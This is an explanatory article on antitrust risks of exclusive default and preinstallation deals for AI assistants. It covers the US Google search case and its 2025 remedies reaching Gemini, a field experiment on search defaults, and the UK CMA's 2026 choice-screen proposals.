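# Exclusive default and preinstallation deals for AI assistants as a competition risk

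## How default deals work, and what the US search case found by 2024

An AI assistant is a product such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini that uses generative AI to answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation. People can install one themselves or use the one that came with their phone. Technology companies therefore make deals with phone makers, wireless carriers and browser developers to have their own assistant already in place. The competition risk is that a firm already dominant in search, above all Google, could use such deals to deny rival assistants the access to customers they need to compete, which competition lawyers call foreclosure.

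The concern about default deals for AI assistants comes from web search. In August 2024, US federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search through more than a decade of deals that made its search engine the default on phones and browsers. When choosing remedies a year later in *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) treated the spread of Google's dominance from search into generative AI as a danger in its own right.

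### The kinds of deal

Preinstallation means placing an app on a device before anyone buys it. On its own, it can be worth little. For example, Perplexity, which makes an AI product for answering questions, has an agreement with Motorola to load its app onto new smartphones. But Mehta noted that the app is not placed on the home screen and that users cannot start it with a wake word (a spoken phrase that calls up an assistant).

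A default is the service that a device or browser uses unless the user changes the setting. It applies to an access point, which is any way to start a search or call an assistant, such as a search box, a side button or a wake word. One phone has several access points, and their defaults can be services from different companies.

Companies usually pay for these positions through a revenue-share agreement, which gives the distribution partner (the phone maker, carrier or browser developer) part of the revenue earned from its users. An exclusive deal also stops the partner from carrying or promoting rivals, either by its terms or in practice. A deal can be exclusive in practice if the contract lets a phone maker add a second search engine but makes the whole revenue share depend on its not doing so, because a maker with that much money at stake will seldom add one. A firm with several popular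 products can also use conditioning, which means granting a licence or payment for one product only if the partner also takes another, or refuses a rival's. For instance, a company that controls an app store could withhold the store from any phone maker that declines to preload its search app.

### From one contract to the next

Most users don't change the default, so the firm that holds it receives their queries. A search engine can auction advertising space on each query. The record of what people typed and clicked also helps it index the web, rank results and pick ads that people will respond to. Mehta found that Google used such data at every stage of the search process.

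A rival without defaults receives fewer queries, so it has less data to learn from. With worse results and less well targeted ads, it earns less from each user. When a default contract comes up for renewal, the rival can offer the partner less, while the incumbent pays for the renewal out of profits that the previous contract protected. Potential entrants can foresee this, so they have less reason to invest.

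An invented example shows how an incumbent can win such a renewal with no exclusivity clause at all. Two firms bid for the default on a phone model. With the default, the incumbent has users on 90% of the phones; without it, on 60%. The rival has users on 40% of the phones with the default and on 10% without. The incumbent earns $30 a year from each user and the rival $15. The yearly value of the default, per phone sold, is then:

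- for the incumbent, (0.90 − 0.60) × $30 = $9.00
- for the rival, (0.40 − 0.10) × $15 = $4.50

The incumbent wins with any offer above $4.50, and at that price it keeps half of the $9 that the default is worth to it. The default shifts the same 30 phones in every hundred whichever firm buys it, because every user one firm gains is a user the other loses. The firm that earns more per user can therefore bid more, and the rival would win if it earned more than $30 per user. At $32, for example, the default would be worth $9.60 to the rival.

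Exclusivity would affect a different group of users: those on the 10% of phones where people seek out the rival even though it is not the default. If an exclusive deal closed off those phones as well, the rival would lose another $1.50 per phone, along with the last users it could learn from. A ban on exclusive deals protects that 10%. It does nothing about the auction for the other 30 points, which the incumbent goes on winning for as long as it earns more per user. (The example leaves out running costs, people who use two services side by side, and any bargaining power of the phone maker's own.)

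### The August 2024 decision

The Department of Justice and 11 states sued Google in October 2020, and 38 more states and territories filed a similar suit about two months later. After a trial in the autumn of 2023, Mehta held that Google had violated Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits monopolisation, in the markets for general search services and general search text ads. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025), he based the finding of monopoly power on Google's dominant market share and on barriers to entry.

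The contracts at issue were between Google and Apple, makers of Android phones such as Samsung, wireless carriers, and browser developers such as Mozilla, the developer of Firefox. They made Google the default search engine on new devices and in browsers. Google spent about $26 billion a year to secure its default positions. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) takes this figure from the decision. The access points covered by these contracts accounted for roughly half of all US search queries. Google's own browser, Chrome, also has Google as its default and accounts for 20% of US searches, but Mehta did not count it as foreclosed by the unlawful contracts.

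US law does not forbid exclusive contracts as such, even for a monopolist, so the ruling depended on the effects of these contracts. The plaintiffs argued that the contracts gave partners such strong reasons not to preinstall a rival that the court should treat them as exclusive. Mehta agreed, including for contracts whose text did not require exclusivity. He found four anticompetitive effects. The contracts closed a substantial part of the market to rivals, denied rivals the queries they needed to improve, and weakened the incentive to invest in search. And because Google could raise the price of text ads without fear of losing advertisers, the contracts produced the profits that paid for the next round of contracts. According to Mehta, these effects reinforced one another in the loop described above.

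Google argued that firms compete for default contracts and that winning one is ordinary business. Mehta thought this argument might have force in a competitive market, but that there had been no real contest here. Nobody except Google had held a default on any Apple or Android device for at least a decade, and Google resisted when partners asked for flexibility. Steptoe's *United States v Google Summary and Potential Implications*, a law firm's account of the ruling, also covers Google's claim that its payments helped partners build better browsers and phones. Mehta rejected this claim, finding that Apple's agreement did not require it to spend the money on its Safari browser and that there was little evidence it had.

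Google's main reply was that it had won on quality. It said it already had 80% of queries before the period at issue, as well as more data than its rivals and the best technology. It added that the plaintiffs had not produced one browser developer, device maker or carrier that wanted a different default search engine, and had no evidence that Apple would have built its own search engine if its contract had been non-exclusive.

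Much of this is true, and Mehta accepted a good deal of it. He called Google's search engine the industry's best, credited its engineers and business decisions, and agreed that Microsoft, which runs Bing, had missed the shift to mobile phones. He also wrote that users' tendency to stick with defaults was a feature of the search market that Google had not created. But the absence of willing partners is weaker evidence than Google claimed, because we would expect it whether rivals had worse products or Google's deals shut them out. A phone maker that can collect more from the incumbent than any rival can afford to pay will not ask for the rival, whether the rival's product is bad or merely earns less.

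Mehta concluded that the deals had contributed significantly to Google's monopoly but were not its only cause. He thought this justified limits on Google's conduct, but not breaking up the company. Google said it would appeal.

### A field experiment on search defaults

It is hard to tell from a trial record whether people use Google because they prefer it or because it was the default. Allcott and his co-authors, five economists at Stanford, the University of Pennsylvania and MIT, designed an experiment to separate the two reasons, and first published the results as a working paper in January 2025. In March and April 2024 they recruited American desktop users from Prolific, an online survey panel, and 2,354 of them installed a browser extension that logged their searches. After exclusions and dropouts, 1,461 remained in the analysis two months later. About 96% of them were Google users at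 the start.

The economists randomly assigned the Google users to a control group or one of three treatments. The Active Choice group had to choose a default search engine and then received step-by-step help setting it. The Default Change group could earn $10 by switching to Bing for two days, and received no reminders after that. The economists offered the Switch Bonus group $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, after which its members had to choose a default in the same way as the Active Choice group.

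Requiring people to choose a search engine barely changed which one they used. Only 1.2% of the Google users in the Active Choice group switched to Bing. Among the few participants who started with Bing, 14% switched to Google, so requiring everyone to choose might even increase Google's share.

Trying Bing had a much larger effect. Of the Google users offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% switched, and a third of those who switched kept Bing when they had to choose again without payment. In the last week of the experiment, Bing had 22% of searches across the Switch Bonus group, including people who had declined the offer, compared with 2.5% in the Active Choice group. Both groups faced the same choice, but most of the Switch Bonus group had already used Bing for two weeks. Of those who kept Bing, 66% said they did so because it was better than they had expected.

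Many people in the Default Change group stayed on Bing. About 81% accepted the $10, and among those who complied, Bing still had 66% of searches after a week and 46% after two months. In the exit survey, 42% of the remaining Bing users said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, while 38% said they preferred Bing. More people stayed on Bing after two days with no later prompt than after two weeks followed by a fresh choice. That is hard to explain without inattention, even allowing for the different shares of people who accepted the two offers.

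Allcott and colleagues fitted these results to a model in which the long-run share of the search engine that is not the default is

*s* = (1 − *φ*) × *S*(*Δ* − *σ*(1 − *δ*)).

Here *φ* is the fraction of users who never think about the setting. *Δ* is how much better people believe the alternative to be (negative if they think it is worse), *σ* is the one-off cost of switching, and *δ* is the weight they give the next period relative to this one. The function *S* gives the fraction of attentive users whose personal taste for the default is weak enough that they leave it. The economists estimate that *σ* is negligible and *φ* is 34%. People underrate Bing, so *Δ* is too low, and those who never leave Google have no occasion to correct it.

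Google's default deals mainly keep people from trying alternatives. They block few people from a choice they would otherwise have made, because most people who use Google prefer it, or think they do. In the economists' simulations, removing every friction, including users' mistaken beliefs, raised Bing's share of US desktop search from 11% to 24%, still far behind Google. Making Bing the default on all browsers raised its share by 39 percentage points but left users worse off by the equivalent of $73 each per year, because many would be stuck with a search engine they liked less.

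The experiment gives less support to the data part of the loop. The economists estimated from Bing's internal logs that access to Google's click and query data would raise the rate at which Bing users click on a result from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this estimate more speculative than the rest, and it leaves out other advantages of size, such as the cost of indexing the web. Still, it is in tension with Mehta's description of user data as "the essential raw material" of a search engine. The economists also secretly reversed the order of Bing's results for some participants. Bing lost an estimated 3.4 percentage points of share, which was not statistically significant, but the data are also consistent with a loss of up to 9 points. If the economists are right, defaults protect an incumbent more through habit and ignorance of rivals than through better results.

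The participants were younger, richer and better educated than American adults in general, and all used desktop or laptop computers. Switching may be harder on phones, where most of the disputed contracts applied. Three of the five economists had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had done litigation consulting for Google.

The experiment also measured web search, not AI assistants. The only exception was a survey question in which Google users compared the two search engines' AI chat features on a scale from −2 (Google a lot better) to 2 (Bing a lot better). Among 156 users who accepted $10 to try Bing, the average was initially −0.34, much closer to indifference than their −1.43 for overall quality. After two weeks with Bing, it had risen by 0.64, which put Bing slightly ahead.

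## How the US court extended its remedies to Gemini in 2025

Google began paying phone makers to carry Gemini while the court was still deciding what to do about its search deals. Its Gemini Commercial Agreement with Samsung took effect on 1 January 2025, less than four months before the remedies hearing opened. Mehta's remedies decision of 2 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), describes the agreement.

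### Google's agreement with Samsung

Google paid Samsung only for phones and tablets that met certain conditions. On a new device, Samsung had to preinstall the Gemini app in the app tray, either in alphabetical order or next to the icon for Google's app store. The wake word and a long press of the side button both had to open Gemini by default. Devices with suitable hardware also had to carry Gemini Nano, a language model that runs on the phone.

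Samsung could earn a monthly sum that varied with how much people used Gemini, a bounty for each device activated, and a share of Gemini's advertising and subscription revenue. The court redacted the amounts. BGR's *Google paid Samsung enormous sums to put Gemini AI on Galaxy S25* quotes David Dahlquist, a lawyer for the Justice Department, who spoke of "an enormous sum of money" in his opening statement. Gemini carried no advertising at the time, so Samsung would receive advertising revenue only if that changed.

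The agreement applied worldwide and ran to the end of 2027, with an automatic renewal for 2028, and the parties could leave each year. It was not exclusive, so Samsung could work with other AI companies and offer them a different wake word, another side-button function or a place on the home screen.

Google had rivals for the Samsung deal. Peter Fitzgerald, its vice president for platforms and device partnerships, testified that Google had considered rivals' offers when making its own, The Spokesman-Review reported. PhoneArena's *Google pays Samsung big bucks to keep Gemini on Galaxy phones* says Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI had all made offers. Google was also far from dominant in assistants. OpenAI put ChatGPT's US share at about 85% in December 2024 and Gemini's at 7%. The agreement could therefore be seen either as a challenger paying to enter a market or as a search monopolist using its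 profits to take over another.

Google's staff expected placement to matter. In a March 2024 email about a possible Samsung deal, Castleberry (2024), a Google director of strategic partnerships, wrote that preloading Gemini would bring in more users and then more paying customers. He thought an offer without preloads would be of little value to either company.

### What rivals told the court

Perplexity's chief business officer, Dmitry Shevelenko, testified that Google's contract with Motorola had stopped the phone maker from setting Perplexity as the default assistant on new devices. Bloomberg's *Google blocked Motorola use of Perplexity AI, witness testifies* (2025) quotes him comparing Google's contracts to a "gun to your head". In *Choice is the Remedy* (2025), a LinkedIn post that became a trial exhibit, Shevelenko accused Google of acting like a mob boss toward phone makers but opposed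 breaking up the company.

The day before Shevelenko testified, Fitzgerald told the court that Motorola's new phones would carry AI apps from Perplexity and Microsoft as well as Google. Bloomberg Law's *Google VP Says Motorola Phones to Add Perplexity, Microsoft AI* (2025) also reports that he said Samsung was talking to several AI companies. Both men's accounts could be true, since Perplexity had obtained preinstallation but not the default.

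On 17 April, only days before the hearing, Google wrote to Motorola to waive the contract's requirements for Google Assistant, its older voice assistant, and to confirm that the contract did not restrict rival assistants. It also sent letters to AT&T and Verizon lifting restrictions on rival AI services. Motorola had wanted its February 2025 contract to settle whether working with another AI company would be a breach. A phone maker that is unsure has reason to avoid such a deal even if the contract allows it.

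Nick Turley, who testified for OpenAI, said distribution was the reason Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers in its search results, far outnumbered ChatGPT searches. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Plaintiffs' Remedies Responsive Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025), cited this as evidence that Google's conduct had limited rivals' distribution. It is weak evidence about assistants, because AI Overviews appear automatically to people using Google Search. OpenAI had also won distribution deals, including with Apple and T-Mobile. Judge Mehta found the market for generative AI highly competitive, with plenty of capital, many new entrants and no model that stayed ahead for long.

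### Why a search case could cover AI assistants

Google argued that generative AI was outside the markets it had monopolised and had played no part in the case against it. But it conceded that Mehta could restrict how it distributed Gemini and Google Assistant, because a court may prohibit conduct of the same type as the unlawful conduct.

For the wider remedies, Mehta relied on the Microsoft litigation of the early 2000s. Microsoft had illegally suppressed "middleware", such as the Netscape browser, that ran on several operating systems and so threatened the dominance of Windows. In 2002 the remedies court extended protection to server software, which was not the middleware at issue in the original case. The court asked whether the newer technology could work like that middleware and had a reasonable possibility of weakening Microsoft's dominance.

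Mehta thought AI assistants passed this test. Like search engines, they answer questions on a wide range of subjects, and they had begun to threaten Google. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because people were using AI chatbots. He thought companies such as OpenAI and Perplexity, rather than the established search engines, had a chance of competing for Safari's default. Google was also merging the two by building generative AI into its search pages.

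Mehta could extend the remedies to Gemini without finding that Google dominated AI assistants. He wanted to protect AI assistants as possible challengers to Google's search monopoly and to keep Google from using that monopoly to win the newer market. He also allowed AI companies to apply for the search data and results that he ordered Google to provide to qualifying competitors.

### Exclusive deals banned, payments allowed

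Google had proposed a ban on exclusive terms and had already rewritten many of its contracts to match. Mehta accepted the core of the proposal and tightened it. For example, he extended a one-year limit on browser contracts to contracts with phone makers and carriers, because long contracts had helped keep rivals out of search.

The plaintiffs also wanted to ban Google from paying for defaults or placement at all. Mehta agreed that there were sound reasons for a ban, because Google's payments gave its partners a strong incentive to change nothing, and ending them might encourage new entrants, perhaps including Apple. The plaintiffs' economist, Tasneem Chipty, estimated that a ban could move 31% of queries to rivals. Mehta found this too speculative, partly because it assumed that partners would change their defaults to keep earning money, but Chipty accepted that some might not do so at first.

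Mehta refused the ban mainly because it might harm Google's partners. If they kept Google as the default, they would receive nothing, and Google would have the same traffic at a fraction of the cost. Google had paid Apple alone an estimated $20 billion worldwide in 2022. If they switched to a weaker search engine, it would pay them less, because it would no longer be bidding against Google and many users would go back to Google anyway. Mozilla feared that losing the revenue could put Firefox out of business. Samsung and Motorola warned of damage to their US businesses, and carriers said the payments helped them subsidise phones. Mehta thought consumers might end up with higher prices and less innovation. He also cited the finding by Allcott and colleagues that making Bing the default on desktop browsers would leave many users worse off.

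The witnesses who predicted these losses worked for companies that received the payments. Still, Chipty agreed that payments might well fall in the early years and that consumers might suffer in the short term.

The argument that a payment ban would hurt partners is weaker for assistants than for search. Most of the feared losses were in search revenue, which partners had relied on for years, whereas Google had begun paying Samsung for Gemini only that January. Mehta did not consider banning payments for Gemini alone. Such a ban would probably have cost partners much less, but it would have been harder to justify while Google was so far behind ChatGPT.

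Mehta acknowledged that Google could still outbid its rivals for defaults. He was more willing to take that risk than he would have been at the first trial, because investors were now putting hundreds of billions of dollars into generative AI. A company with that backing can bid more for a default than it would currently earn from the users it gained, at least while its investors are willing to pay.

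Mehta refused to ban payments for the time being, but said he would reconsider a ban, or a milder measure, if his other remedies did not substantially restore competition. He set no date or market share that would trigger this review. One milder measure would let Google pay for distribution but not for being the default. The plaintiffs had not proposed it, and Mehta thought he had too little evidence to assess it.

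### The final judgment

On 5 December 2025, Mehta entered the *Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), which contains the binding rules. He set it to take effect 60 days later and to last six years from then. Google had asked for three years and the plaintiffs for up to ten.

The judgment uses the term GenAI Product for a generative AI product that has answering broad information-seeking prompts among its principal functions. Gemini is one. Seven clauses determine how Google can distribute such products in the United States:

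- **III.D:** Google may not make a licence for its app store, or for any other Google app, depend on a partner's taking a Google GenAI Product.
- **III.G:** Google may not make a licence or anything else of value depend on a phone maker's or carrier's refusing a rival GenAI Product. "Anything of value" includes technical support and marketing help as well as money.
- **III.J:** When Google pays for one placement of Gemini or Google Assistant, it may not make that payment depend on any other placement of Gemini, Assistant, Search or Chrome, whether on the same device or another.
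- **III.K:** A contract that requires or rewards the distribution of these products must end within a year of the date it was made.
- **III.L:** Google may pay a browser developer for a default at one access point, but not on condition that it also gets a default at another. The contract must last no more than a year and must expressly let the developer promote rivals.
- **III.M:** The same rules apply to Apple's own features. Google could pay to be the default in Safari, for instance, but could not make the money depend on Apple's choosing a Google product for Siri.
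- **III.N:** Google may deliver Search, Assistant and its GenAI Products in one software package, provided that the partner can switch off access to whichever of them it has declined to license.

III.J can lower the price a rival must pay for a single placement. Suppose Google offers a phone maker $5 per phone for the side button, $3 for the wake word and $2 for a spot on the home screen. If the offer were all or nothing, a rival that wanted only the wake word would have to pay more than $10 to make up for the lost package, assuming the maker could not sell the other two placements elsewhere. Under III.J, the rival only has to beat $3. A rival that wants all three placements must still beat $10, so the clause helps it less.

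The judgment treats every phone as a separate device, even two of the same model, so Google can't offer a higher rate to a maker that puts Gemini on its entire range.

Laptops and other devices that run Google's ChromeOS operating system are exempt. The plaintiffs warned that this would allow openly exclusive contracts with the devices' manufacturers. Google replied that nobody had challenged those contracts and that its Chrome browser was inseparable from ChromeOS. Mehta agreed with Google and exempted the devices altogether, so the exemption covers Gemini as well as Chrome.

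### Disputes over the wording

Mehta explained his choices the same day in a second opinion from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, also titled *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). When the evidence left him in doubt, he generally sided with the plaintiffs because they had already proved that Google broke the law.

The plaintiffs wanted "GenAI Product" to mean anything that used generative AI, because they worried that a definition tied to a product's form or main function would miss future products. Google objected that this definition would cover Gmail and Photos features unrelated to search, and proposed several narrower categories instead. Mehta adopted the plaintiffs' broad wording but added Google's requirement about answering questions. The resulting definition covers an assistant like Gemini but not an AI photo editor. It is less clear how it would apply to a future product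 that mostly carried out tasks and seldom answered general questions.

Google also wanted to be able to license Maps or YouTube on condition that a partner took Gemini. It argued that none of these was a monopoly product, that Gemini was new to a competitive market, and that Microsoft used similar conditions for its Copilot assistant. It also said courts should be careful about setting rules for future products, because such rules can prevent a company from finding new ways to serve customers. Mehta saw no evidence for the claim about Microsoft. More importantly, he said, the remedies were meant to let others compete, not to keep Google level with its competitors, and allowing the condition would let Google repeat with Gemini what it had done with search.

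The parties also disagreed about whether the ban should cover conditions that are not written into a contract. Google proposed to ban only agreements containing a prohibited condition. The plaintiffs pointed out that Google could then refuse to license its app store to a phone maker that would not preinstall its products. They said that Google had told them in a meeting that it reserved the right to do this, which Google firmly denied. Google feared that under a broader ban, a stray remark by one employee could lead to contempt proceedings. Mehta thought this unlikely and banned the conditioning itself, written or not. He reasoned that Google should have no problem with the rule if it was as certain as it claimed that it would never do such a thing.

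Google favoured agreements of several years that partners could leave annually without a fee, and said partners wanted this option. The plaintiffs replied that Google could discourage partners from leaving, for example by raising its payments every year. Mehta required contracts to end after one year. Google's partners had usually renewed without seriously considering anyone else, and with a fixed end date, rivals would know when to prepare a bid.

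The rules for Apple and browsers changed late in the process. The plaintiffs first proposed looser terms because they thought Mehta wanted them, then rewrote the terms after he said in October that he did not. Google objected that choosing a browser's default separately for each device made no sense. Mehta accepted that a company like Mozilla might not currently be able to do this, but Samsung makes both phones and a browser, and other companies might do the same.

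The judge rejected a general ban on "any exclusive contract" as too vague to enforce. He also declined to add Google's proposed clause confirming its right to pay for distribution, which he considered unnecessary. Without that clause, payments are lawful because nothing in the judgment forbids them.

### An offer for one side button

Suppose Google offers a phone maker $5 for each US phone whose side button opens Gemini. The table applies the judgment to terms Google might want to attach to this offer.

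| Term | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Google pays $5 for each phone with Gemini on the button | Yes |
| The payment rises if people use Gemini more | Yes, in a contract of one year or less |
| Google pays only if the wake word also opens Gemini | No (III.J) |
| Google pays more per phone if the whole range has Gemini on the button | No (III.J) |
| Google pays only if the maker leaves ChatGPT off the phone | No (III.G) |
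| Google will license YouTube only if the maker accepts the offer | No (III.D), even if Google never writes it down |
| The contract runs for three years, with a right to leave each year | No (III.K) |
| Google pays only if the maker also preinstalls the Gemini app | Unclear |

The last term is unclear because III.J, read literally, bars making payment for one placement conditional on another, but the button can't open an app that isn't on the phone.

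Samsung's January 2025 agreement would violate the judgment in at least two ways if it applied unchanged to US phones, because it ran for three years with annual exits and paid only for devices that had Gemini on both the side button and the wake word. Google had argued that Mehta's September description of the agreement showed that he accepted looser terms for AI products. Mehta replied that he had mentioned it only as evidence that the 2024 ruling was already changing Google's contracts.

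Google can still pay for its assistant to have the side button on every phone the maker sells, as long as it pays for each phone separately and bids again every year. The maker can put ChatGPT elsewhere on the same phones and still keep Google's payment. OpenAI would have to offer more than $5 to get the button.

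## How the UK regulator has treated Gemini and other AI assistants since 2025

The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), can give a company strategic market status in a digital activity and then write rules for how the company runs that activity. It gave Google this status in search on 10 October 2025, five weeks after Mehta's remedies decision. The designation covers the AI-written answers in Google Search but not the Gemini assistant. The CMA has not restricted Google's payments for defaults. Its main proposal for opening up access is a choice screen, which asks users to pick their default from a list. In September 2026 it revised the proposal so that assistants such as ChatGPT could appear on the list.

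### Strategic market status

Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, a company qualifies for strategic market status in a digital activity linked to the UK if its market power there is both substantial and entrenched and its position is strategically significant. Its turnover must also exceed a threshold. The CMA must consider how the activity is likely to develop over at least five years. It does not have to find wrongdoing, and its *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025) contains no such finding about Google.

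In the US, the plaintiffs had to prove that Google's contracts harmed competition before Mehta could order any remedy. The CMA can impose rules on Google without proving that a contract was unlawful, but designation alone imposes no duties. Before imposing each rule, called a conduct requirement, the CMA must consult the public and show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. Google's designation lasts five years, and the CMA can add rules during that time.

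### Why the designation leaves out Gemini

Google handled more than 90% of general search queries in the UK, and Bing, its largest traditional rival, handled less than 5%. No traditional rival had grown materially relative to Google in at least fifteen years. The CMA named Google's distribution agreements, data, advertising scale and influence over access points through Android and Chrome as barriers to competitors. It thought many of these barriers also applied to AI assistants.

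In calculating the 90% figure, the CMA included queries for which an assistant looked up web results, because assistants are most likely to replace search engines for those queries. ChatGPT received well over a billion UK queries of all kinds in June 2025, but the CMA found that people still used assistants for general search far less than they used Google. It also thought Google was well placed to stop assistants from becoming a greater threat, since Google could build generative AI into its search pages and had its own assistant.

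The CMA's designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, a conversational tab in Google Search. The CMA defined Google Search to include everything it returns, however people reach it, so the designation still applies as AI-written answers replace lists of links.

The CMA decided that Gemini, as then offered and used, was outside general search. It found that the assistant uses Google Search results as one of many inputs and that some people sometimes use it much like a search engine, but it considered the evidence mixed and the assistant sector small, new and fast-changing. If people come to use Gemini more like a search engine, the CMA can bring those uses into the designation after a public consultation.

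The CMA can still impose some rules on Gemini in the meantime, because the law sometimes allows rules for products outside the designated activity. In June 2026 it imposed a requirement that gives publishers more control over how Google uses their content in generative AI. The requirement covers the Gemini assistant as well as AI Overviews, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today*, but it does not limit how Google gets Gemini onto phones.

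### Default payments and phone settings

In January 2026 the CMA published its first detailed choice-screen proposal, *User Choice Conduct Requirement* (2026). Drawing on the designation decision, the CMA noted that Google's high-value distribution agreements also shape defaults in the UK. Apple's Safari browser, where Google is the default, handles two to three billion UK searches a month.

The proposal did not cover these agreements, whether with Apple or with Android phone makers. The CMA said it would consider its approach to them in light of the US judgment. So far, therefore, the UK conduct requirements include no equivalent of the US ban on exclusive deals or of Mehta's rule against making payment for one placement depend on another.

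Later in October 2025, the CMA also designated Apple and Google in mobile platforms, which lets it regulate phone settings. For example, it could propose a rule requiring Apple and Google to let users choose which assistant opens with the side button or a wake word, if it could show that the rule was proportionate. The search designation applies only to Google, so a rule for Apple's settings would have to be made under the mobile designation.

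### The January 2026 choice screen

Google has voluntarily shown a search choice screen on many new Android phones in the UK since 2020. The CMA found that only about 20% of Android devices in use displayed it in a given year. Google's own Pixel phones did not show it, nor did Chrome on computers and iPhones. The choice screen listed no generative AI services.

The January draft would have required Google to show a screen that users could not skip when they first used a device or browser, and at least once a year after that. The screen would have listed about 12 services, some popular and others picked at random, with a way to find any other eligible service. The user's choice would have become the default in Chrome's address bar and, on Android, in the search bar on the home screen. Android users would also have had a single setting for changing both at once.

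The CMA proposes a "test-drive" that would let people try a service for about two weeks before committing to it. The idea came partly from an experiment by Allcott and colleagues, in which many people who tried Bing kept using it. The economists paid people to try Bing, but the CMA proposes no payment, so the test-drive will probably attract mostly people who are already curious about alternatives.

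In a June 2025 blog post, the CMA (2025) had said that choice screens might include AI assistants. The January criteria made their inclusion difficult. A service had to cover the full range of uses of a general search engine and provide the search experience people expected. A significant proportion of UK users had to regard it as a general search service, and its provider had to operate and market it with search as a core part. ChatGPT might have failed that last requirement, however well it answered search queries, because people also use it for writing and coding.

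In its March response, OpenAI (2026) asked for the rule to say explicitly that chatbots with web search were eligible for the choice screen. It argued that ChatGPT worked much like AI Overviews and AI Mode, both of which the CMA had counted as search. Without this wording, it argued, Google could cite chatbots as its most capable competitors while keeping them off the screen.

### The revised proposal of September 2026

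On 23 September, the CMA published a second draft that opened the choice screen to AI assistants. *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the CMA did so because Google had announced potentially significant changes to its search service since January and more people were using AI tools to search. In May, Google had redesigned its search box and moved its conversational search to a newer Gemini model. These changes made Google's search service more like a chatbot, which weakened the argument that chatbots are not search services.

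| | January 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Services that meet four criteria, including search as a core part of the service | Services that meet three rewritten criteria, including AI assistants |
| Places on the screen | About 12, partly by popularity and partly at random | Up to 12; if more qualify, the five most popular and seven at random |
| Trial period | About two weeks | At least a week |
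| Yearly prompt | A full screen that users cannot skip | A small notification that they can skip |

In both versions, Google decides which services qualify and runs a new round of assessments every six months. The September draft would also require Google to report its decisions to the CMA. An assistant would have to meet criteria on general search, technical performance and security. Every service on the screen would also have to attribute publishers' content fairly, according to a CMA press release (2026).

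For the first six months, Google would measure popularity by a metric such as Play Store downloads. After that, it would use the rate at which people selected each service on the screen.

The choice screen would not necessarily affect the placements that Google pays for in its Gemini deals. In January the CMA limited the choice screen to Chrome and the Android search bar. It left out Google Assistant and Circle to Search, a feature for searching for something shown on the phone's display, because they handled far fewer searches and rivals might be unable to replace them. A user could therefore choose ChatGPT for the search bar and still get Gemini from the side button, under a deal between Google and the phone maker.

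OpenAI objected that little-used features can grow quickly and that habits are hard to change once formed. It wanted a choice at every Google-controlled access point with a search function. The argument is particularly strong for assistants, because a button or wake word may matter more to them than a browser's address bar.

### The responses

The CMA published the responses on 26 October on its consultation page, *Google's general search services* (2026). There were about 30, according to Wraight's *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule* (2026). They included submissions from Microsoft, Mozilla, Samsung and several publishers' groups.

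Google argued that AI assistants fall outside the search activity covered by its designation. It added that the assistants could push rival search engines off the screen and reduce publishers' traffic, according to EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026).

Four respondents had made a similar argument after the January proposal: Guardian Media Group, the News Media Association, the Professional Publishers Association and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade body. They said AI services should not appear on a search choice screen because the CMA had left Gemini out of the designation.

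The CMA's decisions on Gemini and ChatGPT require different findings, which explains the apparent oddity of treating only ChatGPT as a search service. Before it could put Gemini under the search rules, the CMA had to find that Gemini was part of the activity in which Google held entrenched power. To put ChatGPT on the choice screen, it only needs to find that ChatGPT can serve as a default search service. Judge Mehta had similarly protected rival assistants without finding that Google dominated the assistant market.

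If ChatGPT qualifies under criteria that Gemini would also meet, the CMA will find it harder to defend Gemini's exclusion, because it will have evidence that people can use this kind of assistant as a general search service.

Two respondents in the January round also raised a practical objection, saying that AI services would badly handle navigational queries, in which someone types a website's name to get there. An anonymous *Submission to the Competition and Markets Authority* proposed separate choice screens for search engines and chatbots, because people expect a search service to return a list of links. Separate screens might prevent some disappointment, but they would also keep assistants from competing for Google's search box, where they may be Google's most serious rivals.

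OpenAI supported the September change but objected to giving Google discretion over its competitors' applications. It asked for clearer rules and prompt oversight by the CMA. Academics at SCiDA, a research project on digital competition, had heard participants at the CMA's February roundtables raise a similar concern that Google would interpret vague requirements in ways that limited their effect.

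DuckDuckGo, a small search company, thought the second draft was weaker than the first. *DuckDuckGo says UK choice screen plan leaves 30 million Android phones out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company said about 30 million Android phones already in use would never show the choice screen, and that users could dismiss the yearly notification. DuckDuckGo also objected to measuring popularity by downloads, because people download AI apps for many purposes besides search.

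How the 12 places are filled could matter a great deal to small companies. If 25 services qualified, the five most popular would appear on every screen, and the other 20 would share the remaining seven places, each appearing on 35% of screens (7 ÷ 20). Moving into the top five would therefore nearly triple the number of people who saw a service.

DuckDuckGo says its selection rate in France tripled after it reached the top five there. The figure comes from its own data, and part of the rise could reflect the growing popularity that got it into the top five. OpenAI, which is more likely to have a top-five app, had asked in March for popularity alone to decide which companies appeared.

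On 5 November the CMA was still analysing the responses but expected to make a final decision by the end of the year. The January draft gave Google six months to comply once the CMA imposed the rule. On that timetable, even a December decision would not require the new screens until about the middle of 2027.

### Evidence from existing choice screens

Choice screens have done little to reduce Google's dominance in the UK. A large majority of users who saw the Android choice screen have chosen Google in every month since April 2020. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Comments on CMA Proposed Conduct Requirements for Google Search* (2026) reviews the wider evidence and finds that choice screens alone did not change market conditions in Europe. In the American experiment by Allcott and colleagues, very few Google users switched when required to choose. Judge Mehta declined to make Google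 show choice screens in the US.

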